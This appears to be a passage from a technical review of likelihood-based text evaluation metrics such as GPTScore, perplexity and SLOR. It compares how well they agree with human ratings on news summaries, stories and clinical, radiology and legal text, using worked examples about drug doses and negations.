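Unlike GPTScore, DiffScore allows control over how much context the evaluator gets. On SummEval, the correlation with coherence ratings was 0.149 with 10% of the tokens hidden and 0.394 with 90% hidden. Fluency correlated best when about half the tokens were hidden. The model can often predict a few missing tokens from their neighbours, but when most are missing, it has to rely on what the text as a whole is about. Choosing the best mix of masking levels for each aspect raised the correlation for coherence from 0.331 to 0.390, but did not raise it for fluency or consistency.

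### Why two tests of the same method disagree

Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 large, so the two sets of results should match. Fu and colleagues' figures below are with the instruction.

| Ratings | Fu and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| SummEval consistency | 0.344 | 0.386 |
| SummEval fluency | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| SummEval relevance | 0.281 | 0.250 |
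| REALSumm coverage | 0.413 | 0.109 |
| BAGEL informativeness | 0.422 | 0.154 |

On SummEval, the results agree well. On REALSumm and on BAGEL, a set of descriptions of restaurants in Cambridge, they are far apart.

One reason the figures differ is that, for REALSumm, Fu and colleagues compute correlations within each article, while Lai and colleagues correlate the 25 systems' averages. With only 25 data points, a correlation of 0.109 has a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.48, which includes the older figure. One group also uses Spearman's formula and the other Pearson's.

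The level can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups report similar figures for BARTScore on REALSumm (0.431 and 0.460). Lai and colleagues may have run GPTScore differently. Systems that write longer summaries tend to cover more, but summing log-probabilities penalizes length, while averaging them usually doesn't. The result also depends on whether the program scores the summary given the article or the article given the summary. In the second case, GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens would cut off part of a long article.

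ROUGE-1 is a useful check because it only counts shared words and uses no language model. On Newsroom, its correlations range from 0.26 to 0.34 in the older paper and from 0.08 to 0.13 in the newer one. This difference must come from choices about sampling, references and grouping.

Oliva and colleagues similarly conclude that published correlations across the field aren't directly comparable, because developers validate their scores on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation measures and with human ratings of varying quality. Someone choosing between two scores needs a study that tested both on the same texts in the same way.

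### Copied facts and rephrased facts

The most important contrast in the newer results concerns factual accuracy. Lai and colleagues used two sets of summaries that people had checked for consistency with the source: 235 multi-sentence summaries in the style of CNN articles and 239 one-sentence summaries from XSum.

| Score | CNN summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPTScore, GPT-2 large | 0.690 | 0.119 |
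| BARTScore | 0.714 | 0.227 |
| DiffScore | 0.725 | 0.207 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.613 | 0.208 |

GPTScore appears to detect factual errors well in the CNN summaries, but it is barely distinguishable from a random score on the XSum summaries. CNN summaries often reuse the article's wording, and copied words are both probable and correct, so an invented detail stands out as improbable. XSum summaries rephrase the article, so correct words can be as improbable as incorrect ones. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern, in which automatic scores agreed less with human ratings as summaries became more abstractive, meaning less copied.

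GPT-4 also had trouble with the XSum summaries, so rephrasing isn't only a problem for likelihood scores. Fu and colleagues' results on this dataset are higher, at 0.196 for GPT-2 large and 0.288 for the best evaluator. But all the summaries come from one system, with one summary per article, so a sample of 40 articles gives only 40 points. With a sample that small, the 95% interval around 0.196 runs from about −0.12 to 0.48.

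### Stories

Plain perplexity doesn't compare a text with a source, so stories are a natural test for it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and another 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 115 people to rate the stories on 11 dimensions without telling them who had written each one. They computed perplexity with Llama-3-8B, a much newer and larger model than GPT-2.

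Perplexity correlated most strongly with ratings of how effective the story was (−0.23), followed by elaboration, the richness of detail (−0.21). Most of the other correlations were also negative, so readers slightly preferred predictable stories. Among AI-written stories, no correlation with perplexity exceeded 0.2 in either direction.

These figures understate the true relationship because the ratings are noisy. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, and readers disagree about stories. If half of the variation in the averaged ratings reflected real differences between stories (a reliability of 0.5), even a perfect automatic score could reach a correlation of only about 0.71. The observed −0.23 would then correspond to about −0.33, which is still weak.

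The LLM judge in the study, Llama-3.3-70B, also did badly. It gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 on six dimensions, including originality and creativity, while human readers rated AI-written and human-written stories about equally on most dimensions. On the human-written stories, the judge's highest Kendall's τ with human ratings was 0.31, for elaboration. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

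Tutone and colleagues also computed perplexity under the judge model. The judge gave lower scores to less predictable stories on all 11 dimensions, including surprise and novelty. The relationship was moderately strong for originality and novelty, even though original and novel stories should be less predictable. Other judges may do better, since the study tested only one, which is weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

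### Perplexity against prompting the same model

The fairest way to compare a model's probabilities with its stated ratings is to take both from the same model. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) did this with five open models on eight datasets. It compared perplexity with ratings from three prompts of increasing detail: a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion, and a full scoring guide. It used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 only for ratings.

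They compute the perplexity of the answer given a description of the task, so their measure is closer to GPTScore without an aspect than to the perplexity of a text alone. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings, signed so that higher is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Best of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.367 |
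| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.469 |

Perplexity agrees with human ratings more closely than prompting does for two of the five open models. One of the two is Prometheus 2, which its developers trained specifically to judge text. GPT-4 agrees with human ratings much more closely than any open model does with either method.

Which method agreed better with human ratings depends heavily on what people rated. Perplexity did better on SummEval (0.408 against 0.376 for the best prompt), including on fluency (0.430 against 0.314). Prompting did better on TopicalChat, a set of conversations (0.426 against 0.189), and on Roscoe, a set of reasoning problems with worked solutions (0.392 against 0.159).

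Perplexity had almost no correlation with human ratings of groundedness, a criterion on TopicalChat. The correlations were 0.007 for Llama 3 8B, 0.011 for Phi-3 and 0.084 for Llama 3 70B, and prompting raised them to between 0.23 and 0.30. A fluent reply gets a good likelihood score whether or not it is grounded. For logical correctness, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, about twice that of Llama 3 70B or Phi-3. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade its solution.

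They report a correlation of 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings for harmlessness, and suggest that the models' safety training explains it. A perfect correlation is far more likely to come from having only a handful of examples, since any two points lie exactly on a line. Dropping harmlessness from the seven criteria they list for how well a text is written cuts perplexity's lead over the best prompt from 0.06 to 0.03.

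The judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Generative perplexity also roughly matched the best of Franca and Tong's judges from 2026, but only when ranking whole systems on the fluency and coherence of short openings. Neither result supports using perplexity to check facts or reasoning.

### How far to trust one comparison

Correlations are easier to interpret as the share of pairs in the human order, which is (1 + τ)/2 for Kendall's τ. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's $\rho$ convert to τ as

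$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r, \qquad r = 2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}.$$

The table shows the shares calculated this way from Lai and colleagues' results for GPTScore with GPT-2 large. They are rough because real ratings have ties and aren't normally distributed.

| What people judged | Correlation | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom summaries, four aspects | 0.61 to 0.71 | 72% to 76% |
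| Factual consistency, CNN summaries | 0.69 | 74% |
| Translation quality | 0.31 (τ) | 66% |
| SummEval coherence and consistency | 0.38 to 0.39 | 63% |
| SummEval fluency | 0.32 | 61% |
| SummEval relevance | 0.25 | 58% |
| Factual consistency, XSum summaries | 0.12 | 54% |

On general text, the scores agree moderately with human ratings of fluency, coherence and consistency with the source, and less well with ratings of relevance. They track factual accuracy when correct summaries mostly reuse the source's words. They do little better than chance at judging groundedness, the accuracy of rephrased facts, or the qualities people value in stories.

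A single comparison is weak evidence in most of these cases. If GPT-2 large gives one of two SummEval summaries a higher fluency score, a human rater would disagree about 40% of the time. The GPT-4 judge's correlation of 0.486 on fluency corresponds to disagreement on about 33% of pairs. A large difference between two scores is probably more reliable than a small one, but the published correlations don't show how large it has to be.

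GPTScore did better on pairs of summaries that people had compared for factual correctness. Lai and colleagues used 373 such pairs, and GPT-2 large gave a higher score to the summary that people had judged more accurate in 80% of them. BARTScore also managed 80%, G-Eval 70% and ROUGE-1 57%.

Repeating the comparison on more articles helps if the errors are independent. Suppose one system writes the more fluent summary for each of 100 articles, and the score is higher for that summary 61% of the time. The better system then has about a 98% chance of winning most of the comparisons. But if the score is biased toward the other system because its summaries are longer or because it is related to the evaluator, the same error recurs on every article, and adding articles makes the wrong result look more certain.

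## How specialist terms and facts affect the score

On news summaries, GPT-2 large did little better than chance at checking facts that the summary had rephrased. Medical, legal and technical texts are even harder because a general evaluator often predicts their most informative words worst, and a single ordinary token can be a dangerous error.

In an invented example, a 20-token sentence tells a patient to take 5 mg of a drug. The drug's name is three tokens with a total log-probability of −15, and the other 17 tokens are ordinary words at −1.5 each. Changing the dose to 50 mg lowers the sentence's total log-probability by 0.2. Another altered version replaces the drug's name with "the medicine", which is two ordinary tokens at −1.5 each.

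| Version | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name, 5 mg | 20 | −40.5 | 7.58 |
| Drug name, 50 mg | 20 | −40.7 | 7.65 |
| "The medicine", 5 mg | 19 | −28.5 | 4.48 |

The tenfold overdose raises perplexity by 1%, while leaving out the drug's name lowers it by 41%. Anyone who picked the version with the lowest perplexity would get the one that doesn't name the drug.

### The evaluator's training text

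A rare drug name lowers a text's GPTScore and raises its perplexity because the evaluator model gives a low probability to words that appeared rarely or never in its training data. GPT-2's training data includes some web pages on medicine and law, but OpenAI did not select pages for those subjects.

Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *CardioLM*, measured how much such exposure matters. They took existing language models for seven European languages, trained them further on cardiology and other biomedical text, and scored 94 fictional cardiology cases before and after this training. Clinicians wrote the cases, and translators put each into the other six languages.

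These are masked models, which predict a hidden token from the words on both sides, so the researchers computed pseudo-perplexity by hiding each token in turn and averaging the log-probabilities as usual. They scored whole documents, then only the diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs that a separate model had located. The table gives medians for six of the languages.

| Language | Original model | Whole documents, before → after | Medical terms, before → after |
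|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | General | 49.2 → 10.1 | 209.2 → 10.3 |
| Romanian | General | 15.4 → 7.6 | 40.1 → 8.8 |
| Czech | General | 56.5 → 6.9 | 38.9 → 9.1 |
| English | Biomedical | 29.8 → 4.3 | 12.8 → 3.5 |
| Spanish | Biomedical | 27.9 → 4.0 | 14.2 → 6.9 |
| Italian | Biomedical | 11.2 → 11.6 | 15.5 → 15.4 |

The models use different tokenizers, so perplexity can be fairly compared only within each model, before and after further training. The Swedish model's perplexity was initially about four times as high on medical terms as on the documents as a whole, and further training nearly closed that gap. The English model had already trained on biomedical papers, yet its perplexity on the cases still fell sevenfold, which suggests that research papers are a poor substitute for hospital documents.

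Danu and colleagues scored medical terms separately because most words in a medical letter are not medical. In Dutch, a general model had a pseudo-perplexity of 12.7 on whole documents, against 44.7 for a model trained on hospital records. On medical terms alone, the two were much closer, at 55.4 and 65.2. Tokenizers may explain part of this. Real hospital notes are also terser than the carefully translated test cases, so the medical model's training may have suited the vocabulary of the test cases but not their style.

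Some terms are hard to predict even for an ideal evaluator. If ten drugs are equally likely at some point in a sentence, the correct one has a probability of 0.1 and a negative log-probability of 2.3, which is higher than for the ordinary tokens in the example above. More training can't remove this penalty, because the preceding words alone don't determine which drug is correct.

### Terms split into pieces

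GPT-2's tokenizer has single tokens for common English words but splits many specialist words into several tokens. *BioMedLM* (Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues, 2024) lists examples that its own tokenizer, built from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, keeps whole.

| Term | GPT-2's tokens |
|---|---|
| thrombin | th / rom / bin |
| myocardium | my / ocard / ium |
| cytotoxicity | cyt / ot / oxicity |
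| chromatography | chrom / atography |
| ECG | EC / G |
| immunohistochemistry (capitalized) | Imm / un / oh / ist / ochemistry |

Splitting a term into more tokens lowers a sentence's perplexity if the term's total negative log-probability stays the same, because the sentence's total is averaged over more tokens. Suppose the drug name in the example contributes 15 to that total however the tokenizer divides it. The sentence's perplexity is 9.5 if the name is one token, 7.6 if it is three and 6.3 if it is five. The last pieces of a long term are also often easy to predict from the first ones.

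Splitting a word into pieces raises perplexity only if it makes the whole word less probable. That could happen with "thrombin" if the model has learned little about the sequence "th", "rom", "bin", whose pieces also occur in unrelated words.

The distortion is larger in masked models because they predict each piece of a split word using the pieces on both sides. Danu and colleagues used two scoring programs, one of which hides the later pieces of the word as well as the piece being scored. For the original English model, the median score for medical terms was 12.8 with the later pieces hidden and 2.4 with them visible. The relative gap was narrower on whole documents, at 29.8 against 16.1. A split term can therefore look difficult or easy depending on whether the program hides its later pieces.

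Experiments with better tokenizers suggest that splitting specialist terms does limited harm to what a model learns. Bolton and colleagues trained two small models on the same biomedical text. The model with a specialist tokenizer answered 35.0% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, and the model with GPT-2's tokenizer answered 33.1%. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) presents a tokenizer that divides medical terms into meaningful parts more accurately, but using it did not improve the model's prediction of hidden words or its recognition of medical terms.

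All of these models trained on large amounts of biomedical text, so they had far more chances than GPT-2 to learn the split terms. For a general evaluator, lack of exposure to these terms is probably a bigger problem than the splitting, which mostly results from it.

### Shorthand and set phrases

Clinical notes are full of abbreviations, misspellings and measurements. A doctor might write "Pt c/o SOB x3d, denies CP" for a patient who complains of three days of shortness of breath and denies chest pain. Spelling this out adds tokens that are easy to predict, such as "of breath" after "shortness", so the longer version will usually have lower perplexity under a general evaluator, even though the medical content is the same. Each version's perplexity is also the same whether the reader is a patient, who would prefer the long version, or a busy cardiologist, who might prefer the short one.

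Conventions also vary within a field. The share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat is abbreviated LVEF in English and Dutch notes, FEVI in Spanish and EFLK in Czech. Hospitals and specialties add their own abbreviations, so an evaluator trained on one hospital's notes may still do badly on another's.

Legal drafting can raise or lower the score. An opening such as "Notwithstanding subsection (2)" is rare in ordinary prose and may lower the score. But statutes and contracts repeat defined terms in full where other writers would use "it", and a repeated phrase is easy to predict once the evaluator has processed it. A long contract made of standard clauses could therefore score better than a clearly written letter explaining it.

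Common words can have specialist meanings. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) gives the example of "tears", which in a medical note can mean ruptures in muscle tissue. A text can misuse such a word without containing any improbable tokens.

### Small errors in a long average

The change from 5 mg to 50 mg moved the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by 1%. In a 300-token letter, the same change would move it by 0.07%. Even if the wrong dose were 20 times less probable than the right one, which would lower the natural log-probability by about 3, the letter's perplexity would rise by only 1%. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them preserves the full difference of 3, but harmless differences in wording between two letters of that length can easily change the sum by far more.

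A factual error may not lower the score. If a text wrongly gives a dose as 50 mg, and 50 mg is more common in the evaluator's training data than the correct dose, the evaluator may assign the wrong number a higher probability.

Deleting a negation can similarly improve a sentence's perplexity. Suppose the tokens in a 20-token sentence from a radiology report have an average natural log-probability of −1.5, and the word "no" before "evidence of pneumonia" has one of −2.5. Deleting "no" reverses the finding. Even if the next word's log-probability then falls by 0.3, the sentence's perplexity improves from 4.48 to 4.32, because "no" was harder to predict than the average token.

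Lai and colleagues give a real example of an average hiding a serious fault, though the fault is poor organization rather than a wrong fact. Experts rated one news summary 5 out of 5 for coherence and another 1 out of 5, but DiffScore gave the good summary a mean token score of −2.39 and the bad one a slightly better −2.34. Looking only at the worst tokens would not have been safe either, since the three hardest tokens in the good summary were all punctuation marks.

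Restricting the score to the tokens that carry facts does not clearly improve it. Lai and colleagues tested this on news summaries by changing which tokens DiffScore hid. Its correlation with ratings of factual consistency was 0.406 when it hid tokens at random, 0.402 when it hid all content words, and 0.267 when it hid only names and other entities. Doses or legal dates might behave differently.

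### Subtracting word frequency

A more principled correction is based on the fact that a rare word makes a sentence less probable without making it worse. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) compares "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". People find the two about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, removes this effect by subtracting each token's general frequency:

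$$\text{SLOR}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log p(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_u(x_i)\right].$$

Here $p_u(x_i)$ is the unigram probability of $x_i$, the share of tokens in a large body of text that are $x_i$. SLOR measures how much the context helps the evaluator predict the words, and a higher score is better.

We can apply it to the drug example by assuming that each ordinary token has a log frequency of −6 and each piece of the drug name −9. The last row adds an equally rare drug that the evaluator never learned to associate with its context, so its probability is no higher than its general frequency. All the figures are invented.

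| Version | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name that fits a learned context | 7.6 | 4.43 |
| "The medicine" | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| Drug name the evaluator has not learned to place | 13.8 | 3.83 |

SLOR almost removes the penalty for naming the first drug, but naming the second still lowers the score, although the sentence may be just as correct. This is because SLOR's subtraction corrects for a word being rare in general, but not for gaps in the evaluator's training.

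#### How well SLOR works

In early tests on general text, SLOR agreed with human ratings better than the average log-probability did. Lau and colleagues created sentences of varying quality by translating English text into another language and back. They scored the sentences with a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model. Using SLOR instead of the average log-probability raised the correlation with human acceptability ratings from 0.39 to 0.53 on sentences from the British National Corpus, and from 0.46 to 0.57 on Wikipedia sentences.

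Averaging only the worst-scoring half of the words, after adjusting for frequency, raised the Wikipedia correlation further, to 0.62, but made no difference on the other set. This method could help expose an isolated grammatical error, but it would barely help with the wrong dose. That error lowers the total log-probability of the 20-token sentence by 0.2, so averaging over the worst ten tokens instead of all 20 increases the drop in the average from 0.01 to 0.02.

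Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, tested SLOR on 2,955 machine-shortened sentences and short paragraphs that people had rated for fluency. SLOR's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.403 for average log-probability and 0.325 for perplexity. Average log-probability and perplexity rank texts identically, but Pearson's correlation also depends on the spacing of the scores, and perplexity widens the gaps between the worst texts.

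When Kann and colleagues switched from whole words to word pieces, SLOR's advantage over the average log-probability fell from 0.051 to 0.024. They suggest that frequency matters less for pieces. GPT-2 also uses word pieces, which is a problem for specialist terms. The piece "bin" occurs in many common words, so its frequency doesn't reflect how rare "thrombin" is, and SLOR's correction is too small.

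For other terms, SLOR subtracts too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, note that the name of a chemical compound is rare overall but fairly common within a scientific article. A model that uses the context well already gives it a good probability. They replaced SLOR's fixed formula with one that has two adjustable numbers:

$$\frac{\log p(x) - \beta \log p_u(x) + \gamma}{n}.$$

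SLOR is the special case with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, and $p_u(x)$ is the product of the token frequencies. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to human ratings of 1,450 sentences. The best $\beta$ was below 1 for every model they tested and tended to fall as models grew. For two of the larger models, the fitted formula raised the correlation with ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR. Getting the same benefit on legal or medical text would probably require fitting the formula to ratings from lawyers or doctors.

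Overcorrection also gives writers a new way to inflate the score, because repeating jargon would raise it faster than writing ordinary words. If the drug name appears a second time and its total negative log-probability is now only 0.5, its three tokens contribute an average of 8.8 each to SLOR, nearly twice as much as an ordinary token.

The frequencies are also hard to obtain, since they should come from the evaluator's own training data and OpenAI did not release GPT-2's. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) instead estimates them from English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had removed from GPT-2's training data.

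Results with other models and sentences are less encouraging. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), SLOR and the average log-probability beat the other measures, but they correctly ranked a random grammatical sentence against a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Accuracy was about 80% when the two sentences differed only in the grammatical point being tested, which controls for most of the vocabulary and length without any formula.

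### Subtracting the score without the source

If the text has a source, a user can instead compute the pointwise mutual information introduced earlier, which is the text's score with the source minus its score without it.

Lai and colleagues tested this subtraction on summaries of the wrong article and summaries with damaged wording, and found a similar pattern for DiffScore and BARTScore. The table shows averages per token.

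| Summary | DiffScore without source | DiffScore difference | BARTScore without source | BARTScore difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.41 | +1.88 | −3.97 | +2.61 |
| Fluent, wrong article | −3.42 | +0.11 | −3.97 | −0.26 |
| Right article, damaged wording | −4.61 | +1.77 | −5.28 | +2.27 |

The score without the source changes when the wording is damaged but not when the article is the wrong one, so a user who needs both fluency and relevance has to keep the two numbers separate. Adding them gives the original score again.

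This correction can turn a rare term into an advantage. Suppose the drug sentence summarizes a note that names the drug. The evaluator can copy the name from the note, so the name's negative log-probability falls from 15 without the note to 1 with it. For each ordinary token, it falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The average drop is then 1.13 for the sentence that names the drug and 0.50 for the vague one.

A wrong dose still has little effect on the score. Suppose the penalty for "50" is higher than for the correct "5" by 3 with the note and by 0.2 without it. The average difference drops by 0.14, to 0.99. The overdose is now easier to detect in a matched pair, but it still scores nearly twice as high as the vague sentence, which contains no error. Lai and colleagues replaced entire summaries, so their result does not show that the method can catch one wrong number.

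### Terms the evaluator never learned

Neither subtraction adds information to the evaluator. Suppose a hospital note says that a patient takes Lasix and the summary says furosemide, the generic name for the same drug. An evaluator that has learned the connection gives "furosemide" a higher probability after reading the note. One that hasn't doesn't raise the probability, and may give a higher score to a summary that copies "Lasix" into the wrong sentence. SLOR would reduce the penalty for "furosemide" being rare, but it would do the same for any wrong drug name made of equally rare tokens.

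A model can be trained further on the field's text, but better prediction of specialist terms does not guarantee better use of them. Danu and colleagues trained their original and adapted models to mark diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs in cardiology reports. They measured performance with F1, which penalizes both wrongly marked terms and missed ones. The adapted Spanish model's pseudo-perplexity was a seventh of the original's, yet both had an F1 of 0.73. Across the languages, adaptation changed F1 by at most 0.04, and in Dutch it lowered F1 for drugs from 0.87 to 0.83. Both versions received the same annotated examples before this test, which may have closed an earlier gap.

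Keng and Sun tested knowledge of terms more directly by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models were given a patient note and had to choose the correct definition of a term in it from five options. In the other, they had to decide whether a term was jargon in its context.

| Task | General model | Medical model | Chance |
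|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The medical model was also overconfident. Its accuracy on the answers it rated most likely was well below the probabilities it gave them. An evaluator with this fault could give a very good score to a medical statement that is fluent but wrong.

The difference on definitions is small enough to be due to chance. The difference on the second task is statistically significant, but the labels are questionable. In nearly all the extra errors, the medical model classified a term as jargon when the answer key labelled it ordinary. Every term in the test came from a list that experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then relabelled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to a non-medical one in the online dictionary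 Wiktionary, so some of those errors may be defensible answers.

The study shows that a model trained on medical data can still be no better than its general counterpart at choosing what a medical term means. It is too narrow to show that every medical model is a worse evaluator, because it covers one pair of models and scores the letters of answer options instead of the words of a text.

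## Tests on medical, legal and scientific text

Researchers test likelihood scores on specialist text in two ways. In some studies, people who know the field rate text written by a system, and the researchers check whether the score agrees with the ratings. In others, researchers use a model's perplexity on fixed text written by experts to estimate how much the model has learned about the field. A model can do well on expert text and still be poor at evaluating generated text, because expert text contains few bad passages and so barely tests whether the model scores them lower.

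Few published studies seem to compare GPTScore or GPT-2's perplexity with ratings by doctors or lawyers. The closest evidence concerns BARTScore, which also scores a text by the probability of its words.

### Clinical notes

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, compared 21 automatic scores, including BARTScore, with the judgments of trained annotators with medical backgrounds. For three collections of notes, the annotators broke each generated note and its human-written reference into single facts, such as a family history of heart disease, and counted how many were correct, incorrect, invented or missing in the generated note.

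The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the share of invented facts and the share of omitted facts. A good metric should have a strongly negative correlation in every column. ROUGE-1 precision is the share of the generated note's words that also appear in the reference, and ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the generated note. MedBARTScore is a version of BARTScore that gives medical words twice the weight of other words.

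| Score | Invented, short notes (400) | Invented, radiology (182) | Invented, long notes (54) | Omitted, short notes | Omitted, radiology | Omitted, long notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.66 | −0.26 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| MedBARTScore | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.67 | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.73 | 0.06 | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.39 | −0.60 | −0.74 | −0.84 |

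BARTScore detects invented facts about as well as simple word counting on two of the three collections, and better on the short notes. It is much worse than ROUGE-1 recall at detecting omissions, which is expected if the program scores the generated note given the reference. Leaving out an allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one, so a likelihood score used on clinical notes needs a second measure for omissions.

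The high correlations on long notes are partly an artefact. Ben Abacha and colleagues explain that people wrote the references by editing drafts from summarization models, so the references and the generated notes are likely to share wording. With only 54 notes, the 95% interval for BARTScore's correlation of −0.66 is also wide, from about −0.79 to −0.48.

The team also had annotators mark wrong or missing phrases in 9,222 sections of consultation notes, which makes sampling error small. BARTScore's correlation with invented phrases was −0.42 for the doctor's assessment, −0.27 for the examination, −0.26 for the history of the illness and −0.16 for test results. Squaring these values shows that BARTScore accounts for between 18% of the variation in invented phrases, in the assessment, and 3%, in test results, where a single wrong value matters a great deal.

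None of these figures shows whether BARTScore can detect a wrong dose. Ben Abacha and colleagues count a dose miscopied from the source as an incorrect fact, not an invented one. BARTScore's correlation with factual precision, the share of a note's facts that are right, was 0.37, 0.38 and 0.61 on the three collections. But incorrect and invented facts both lower factual precision, and the study gives no separate correlation for incorrect facts.

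#### Giving medical words more weight

MedBARTScore is meant to address the problem that a few medical words carry most of a note's meaning. A program finds the medical words by looking them up in a large medical vocabulary.

The change improved the score on the short notes, made no difference on the long ones and made the score worse on radiology reports. The radiology result is the most trustworthy because Ben Abacha and colleagues did not use the radiology reports when choosing which scores to include. They tested more than 50 scores and variants and chose 21 by their correlations on the short notes and the consultation notes, so the results on those notes may look better than they would on new data.

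Doubling the weight of medical words increases the penalty for an invented diagnosis, but also for a correct term that the reference words differently. So whether the weighting helps depends on how often a system invents terms and how often it rephrases them.

FactCC and QUALS, two factual-consistency measures developed on news summaries, also gave poor early results, so the researchers dropped them.

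### Doctors' corrections

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) measured the quality of notes by how much correction they needed. Five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, they corrected five notes, four written by models and one by the consulting doctor, without being told that one was human. The researchers timed each correction and had the doctors list every incorrect statement and omission. The whole task took each doctor about 30 hours.

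The study compared these results with 18 automatic measures. None was a likelihood score, but the results set a standard that one would have to meet. The number of sentences in a note had a Spearman correlation of 0.413 with the time needed to correct it. When the consulting doctor's note served as the reference, only three measures beat that figure:

- Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, at 0.547
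- BERTScore, at 0.497
- METEOR, a word-matching measure, at 0.415

The best measure uses no medical knowledge and no language model. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that it does well because correction time also depends on how much someone has to type. The measures might therefore rank differently if they were compared with quality ratings instead.

The doctors often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, both below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the lowest acceptable value. The doctors also found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the consulting doctors' own notes. A senior clinician checked one of those notes and found that the supposed errors were conditions the consulting doctor had reasonably inferred. Averaging five doctors'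 judgments reduces this noise, but a study with one rater per note could make a good automatic metric look bad.

Doctors disagree about what a note should include, so scoring a generated note against a single reference is risky. If the reference leaves out four things that another doctor would include, a likelihood score can penalize the generated note for including them.

Scoring a note against the consultation transcript would avoid this, but the transcript is too long for GPT-2 to process in one pass. The mock consultations lasted about ten minutes, or roughly 1,500 words at normal speaking speed, and GPT-2's limit is 1,024 tokens. A newer evaluator could process the whole transcript. Moramarco and colleagues released their notes, corrections and scores, so testing GPTScore on them would need no new work from doctors.

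### Radiology reports

Much of the recent work on judging medical text uses ReXVal, a set of 200 radiology reports for 50 imaging studies, in which six radiologists counted the errors. *RaTEScore* (2024) describes a score whose Kendall correlation with the average error count was 0.527, higher than that of any existing measure it was compared with.

*RadRef* (2026) casts doubt on what such a figure means. Across all 200 reports, the error count has a Kendall correlation of 0.546 with report length alone. Longer reports contain more statements that could be wrong, and difficult cases may need longer reports. If RaTEScore's figure also comes from pooling all the reports, a simple word count would have correlated with the error count just as well.

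Length would also distort a test of GPTScore, making the results weak evidence about medical accuracy. A summed GPTScore is lower for long reports, so it would probably fall as the pooled error counts rose, even if it reflected no knowledge of radiology. An averaged GPTScore, or perplexity, tends to improve with length, so it could be better for reports with more errors.

*RadRef* controls for the difficulty of the case by comparing only reports on the same radiograph. A score is correct on a pair if it is higher for the report in which the radiologists found fewer errors. ReXVal has four reports per study, which gives at most 300 such pairs. The reports in a pair can still differ in length.

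How reports are grouped can change which scores look useful. *RadEval* (2025) compared common measures with radiologists' counts of significant errors, once across all reports and once within each study. In the pooled test, BLEU and BERTScore had no statistically significant relation to the counts, and CheXbert, which compares the medical conditions that a classifier finds in two reports, was higher for reports with more errors. Within studies, BLEU and BERTScore were among the three best measures, but no measure tracked the number of insignificant errors.

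### Legal summaries

Evidence on legal text is more limited. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) compared standard measures with human evaluation of legal document summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L had Kendall correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human results, while BERTScore and ROUGE-2 had 0.2 to 0.4.

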